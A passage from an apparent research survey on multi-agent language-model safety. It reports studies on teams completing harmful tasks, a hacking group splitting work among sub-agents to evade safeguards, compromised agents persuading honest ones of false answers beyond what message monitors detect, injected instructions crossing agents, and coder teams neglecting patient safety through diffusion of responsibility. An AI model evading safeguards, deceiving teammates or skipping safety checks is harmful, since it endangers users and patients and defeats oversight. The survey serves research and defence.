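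Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase to how teams divide work. A specialist told only to click a button can't see what the click is for, and the agent that divides up the work may not judge the task as a whole. In the browser mesh, every agent saw the full request, and the team refused about as often as the single agent. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which a hacking group split a campaign among sub-agents to get around the agents' safeguards.

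The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. When two specialists shared the browser tasks, the rate rose from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for a Llama model. The newer GPT-5.4 did not exceed 3% on these tasks in any design, and it completed none of the harmful coding tasks.

A second comparison gave more mixed results. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o alone and in five team designs built with common software frameworks. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks completed, with the lowest and highest figures among the teams.

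| Test | Single agent | Lowest team | Highest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running risky code | 62.5 | 24.5 | 83.7 |
| Instructions injected into a request | 81.5 | 70.7 | 99.0 |
| Harmful tasks on websites | 46.0 | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| Harmful use of tools | 57.3 | 19.0 | 65.9 |

Teams did worse than the single agent in 7 of 19 comparisons and better in 12. The single agents' different results may explain part of the disagreement with Hagag and colleagues. Their single agent completed only 10% of the harmful browser tasks, which left teams little room to complete fewer, while the one Arora and colleagues tested completed 46% of its website tasks.

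Some of the apparent safety probably came from failing at tasks rather than refusing them. One centralised team refused 12% of the risky code tasks, while the single agent refused 28%. The team still completed fewer of them because it started but failed to finish 35%, compared with 10% for the single agent.

The direction of the effect depends on the task and on what each agent can see, as it did for the robots controlled by one policy or several. But the two sets of studies measure different things, because an attacker of a learned team tries to lower its reward, whereas the attacker in the language-model studies wants the team to succeed at a harmful task. In the browser tests, the specialist teams that were easiest to misuse were also slightly better at ordinary tasks than the single agent.

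### One faulty member

Research on faulty members is closer to the work on compromised agents. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent unreliable in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages. The teams wrote code, solved arithmetic puzzles, translated sentences and judged texts. The table gives average scores out of 100 with GPT-3.5, including a test in which the single agent was faulty.

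| Arrangement | No fault | Rewritten instructions | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.0 | 21.7 | 31.7 |
| Chain | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Group discussion | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 |
| Hierarchy | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 |

Chains lost 23.7 points, group discussions 10.5 and hierarchies 5.5, averaged over GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and both kinds of fault. The paper's conclusion has different figures for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2%, which match the relative losses with GPT-3.5 in the table.

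Huang and colleagues conclude that every kind of team is more resilient than a single agent. All the teams did score higher than the single agent when a fault was present, but the test favored them, because the single agent was entirely faulty while a hierarchy of three or four agents still had two or three working members. Even so, inserted errors lowered the chains' scores by 17.4 points, slightly more than the single agent's drop of 16.3.

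The arrangements also came from different systems with different instructions. Huang and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving teams of four agents the same arithmetic puzzles. Depending on the fault, the score fell from 36 to 30 or 28 for a team with one leader, and from 28 to 20 or 16 for a team in which everyone talked to everyone. Each of the 50 puzzles was worth two points, so the team with a leader lost one or two fewer correct answers than the other team.

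The damage also depends on which member is faulty, as it does in learned teams. A five-agent coding team solved 50% of its problems normally, 26.8% with a faulty engineer and 22% with a faulty product manager, who assigns the work.

Some of the damage could be repaired without retraining a network, which defences for learned teams usually require. One chain's coding score fell from 76.2 to 43.3 when its coder had faulty instructions. It recovered to 75.0 when Huang and colleagues told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector to correct messages. However, the faulty agent didn't adapt to the inspector, so the repair might not hold against an attacker that did.

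### Whether honest agents dilute a false claim

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. An attacker controlled none, one or three of the agents and used them to keep asserting the same wrong answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked every honest agent the question. They used six models, none among the strongest of 2026, and chose questions to which the models almost never gave that wrong answer unprompted.

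Without an attacker, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the wrong answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. These figures are direct evidence that harm spread beyond the compromised agents, because they count only honest agents' answers. Most studies of attacks on learned teams don't measure each honest agent separately. Agents that had adopted the false answer also helped spread it.

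Extra honest agents gave little protection. In a separate test, one attacker convinced 45.6% of honest agents when it faced each alone, and 39.3% when it faced nine together. The difference was not statistically significant, although the attacker's share of the messages fell from half to a tenth. Extra honest members helped the connected vehicles much more, but honest vehicles kept sending accurate data, whereas an honest agent in a discussion can abandon the right answer and argue for the wrong one.

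A monitor that reads only the agents' messages would underestimate the damage. With three attackers, honest agents privately held the false answer in 51.6% of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. Agents that still gave the right answer in private openly rejected the false one in just 61.9% of their turns. The honest agents had no warning that anyone might lie and no instruction to check facts, so a team with a fact-checker might do better.

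Other studies disagree about the effect of team size. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that one saboteur did little harm to teams that ranked items by their usefulness for survival. It suggests that these teams average opinions, which dilutes both a saboteur's ranking and an expert's. But in *Who's the Mole?* (2025), the accuracy of coding teams with one covert malicious member fell from 0.56 to 0.31 as the team grew from three agents to six. The different tasks may explain the different results, since a team can compromise on a ranking, while one wrong step may make a whole program fail. Some of the fall may also come from the difficulty of coordinating six agents.

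### Instructions that pass between agents

An injected instruction can travel through a team because one agent's output is another's input, but the division of labour can also stop it. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) tested two known attacks on single agents and on teams. Neither attack made the teams take harmful actions such as deleting files. In one team, the agent that read the instruction had no direct route to the agent able to carry it out. An attack designed for that team's arrangement got through, so the arrangement protected the team only against attackers who did not take it into account. Several defences for image classifiers had also failed against attacks designed for them.

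Protecting each agent separately may not be enough either. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested CaMeL, a defence that prevents untrusted data from controlling what an agent does, on 949 injected tasks per model. Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL reduced successful attacks to nearly zero. The remaining attacks succeeded because untrusted data lost its "untrusted" label when it passed from one agent to another. A version that kept the label across the whole team stopped them all.

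This weakness does seem specific to teams, since a single agent has no such handover. It has no close counterpart in StarCraft teams, whose members don't take instructions from each other. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though according to the paper, stronger attacks might have succeeded.

### Less safe with no attacker

Even when nobody attacks it, a team can act less safely than one agent. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this across 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

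In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so in a test group of 100, treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients and discharging everyone else costs an average of $1,445. The team had a project manager and eight coders who each wrote one part of the program.

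With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a more capable model doesn't reliably make a safer team, although in Hagag and colleagues' tests the newest models were the best at resisting harmful requests.

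Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would miss patients, or try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage across the five models from 24 points to 4, so they statistically explained 84% of the gap. The link was much less clear for the news task. A language model identified the behaviours from the agents' records after being told how each run had ended, which may have made the link look stronger than it was.

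Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, who was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to the level of single agents.

Independent mistakes alone can account for some team shortfalls. In one test in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), ten agents each made the right final choice 96% of the time, and all ten were right in 68.9% of runs, close to the 66.5% expected if their mistakes were independent.

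Teams trained by reinforcement learning also fail without an attacker, for example when two agents each expect to succeed and collide. The sepsis coders had a different problem, because each could do its own part properly while none checked the whole. Naming a safety lead helps agents that can read the instruction and act on it, but there is no reason to expect it to help a team of StarCraft units.
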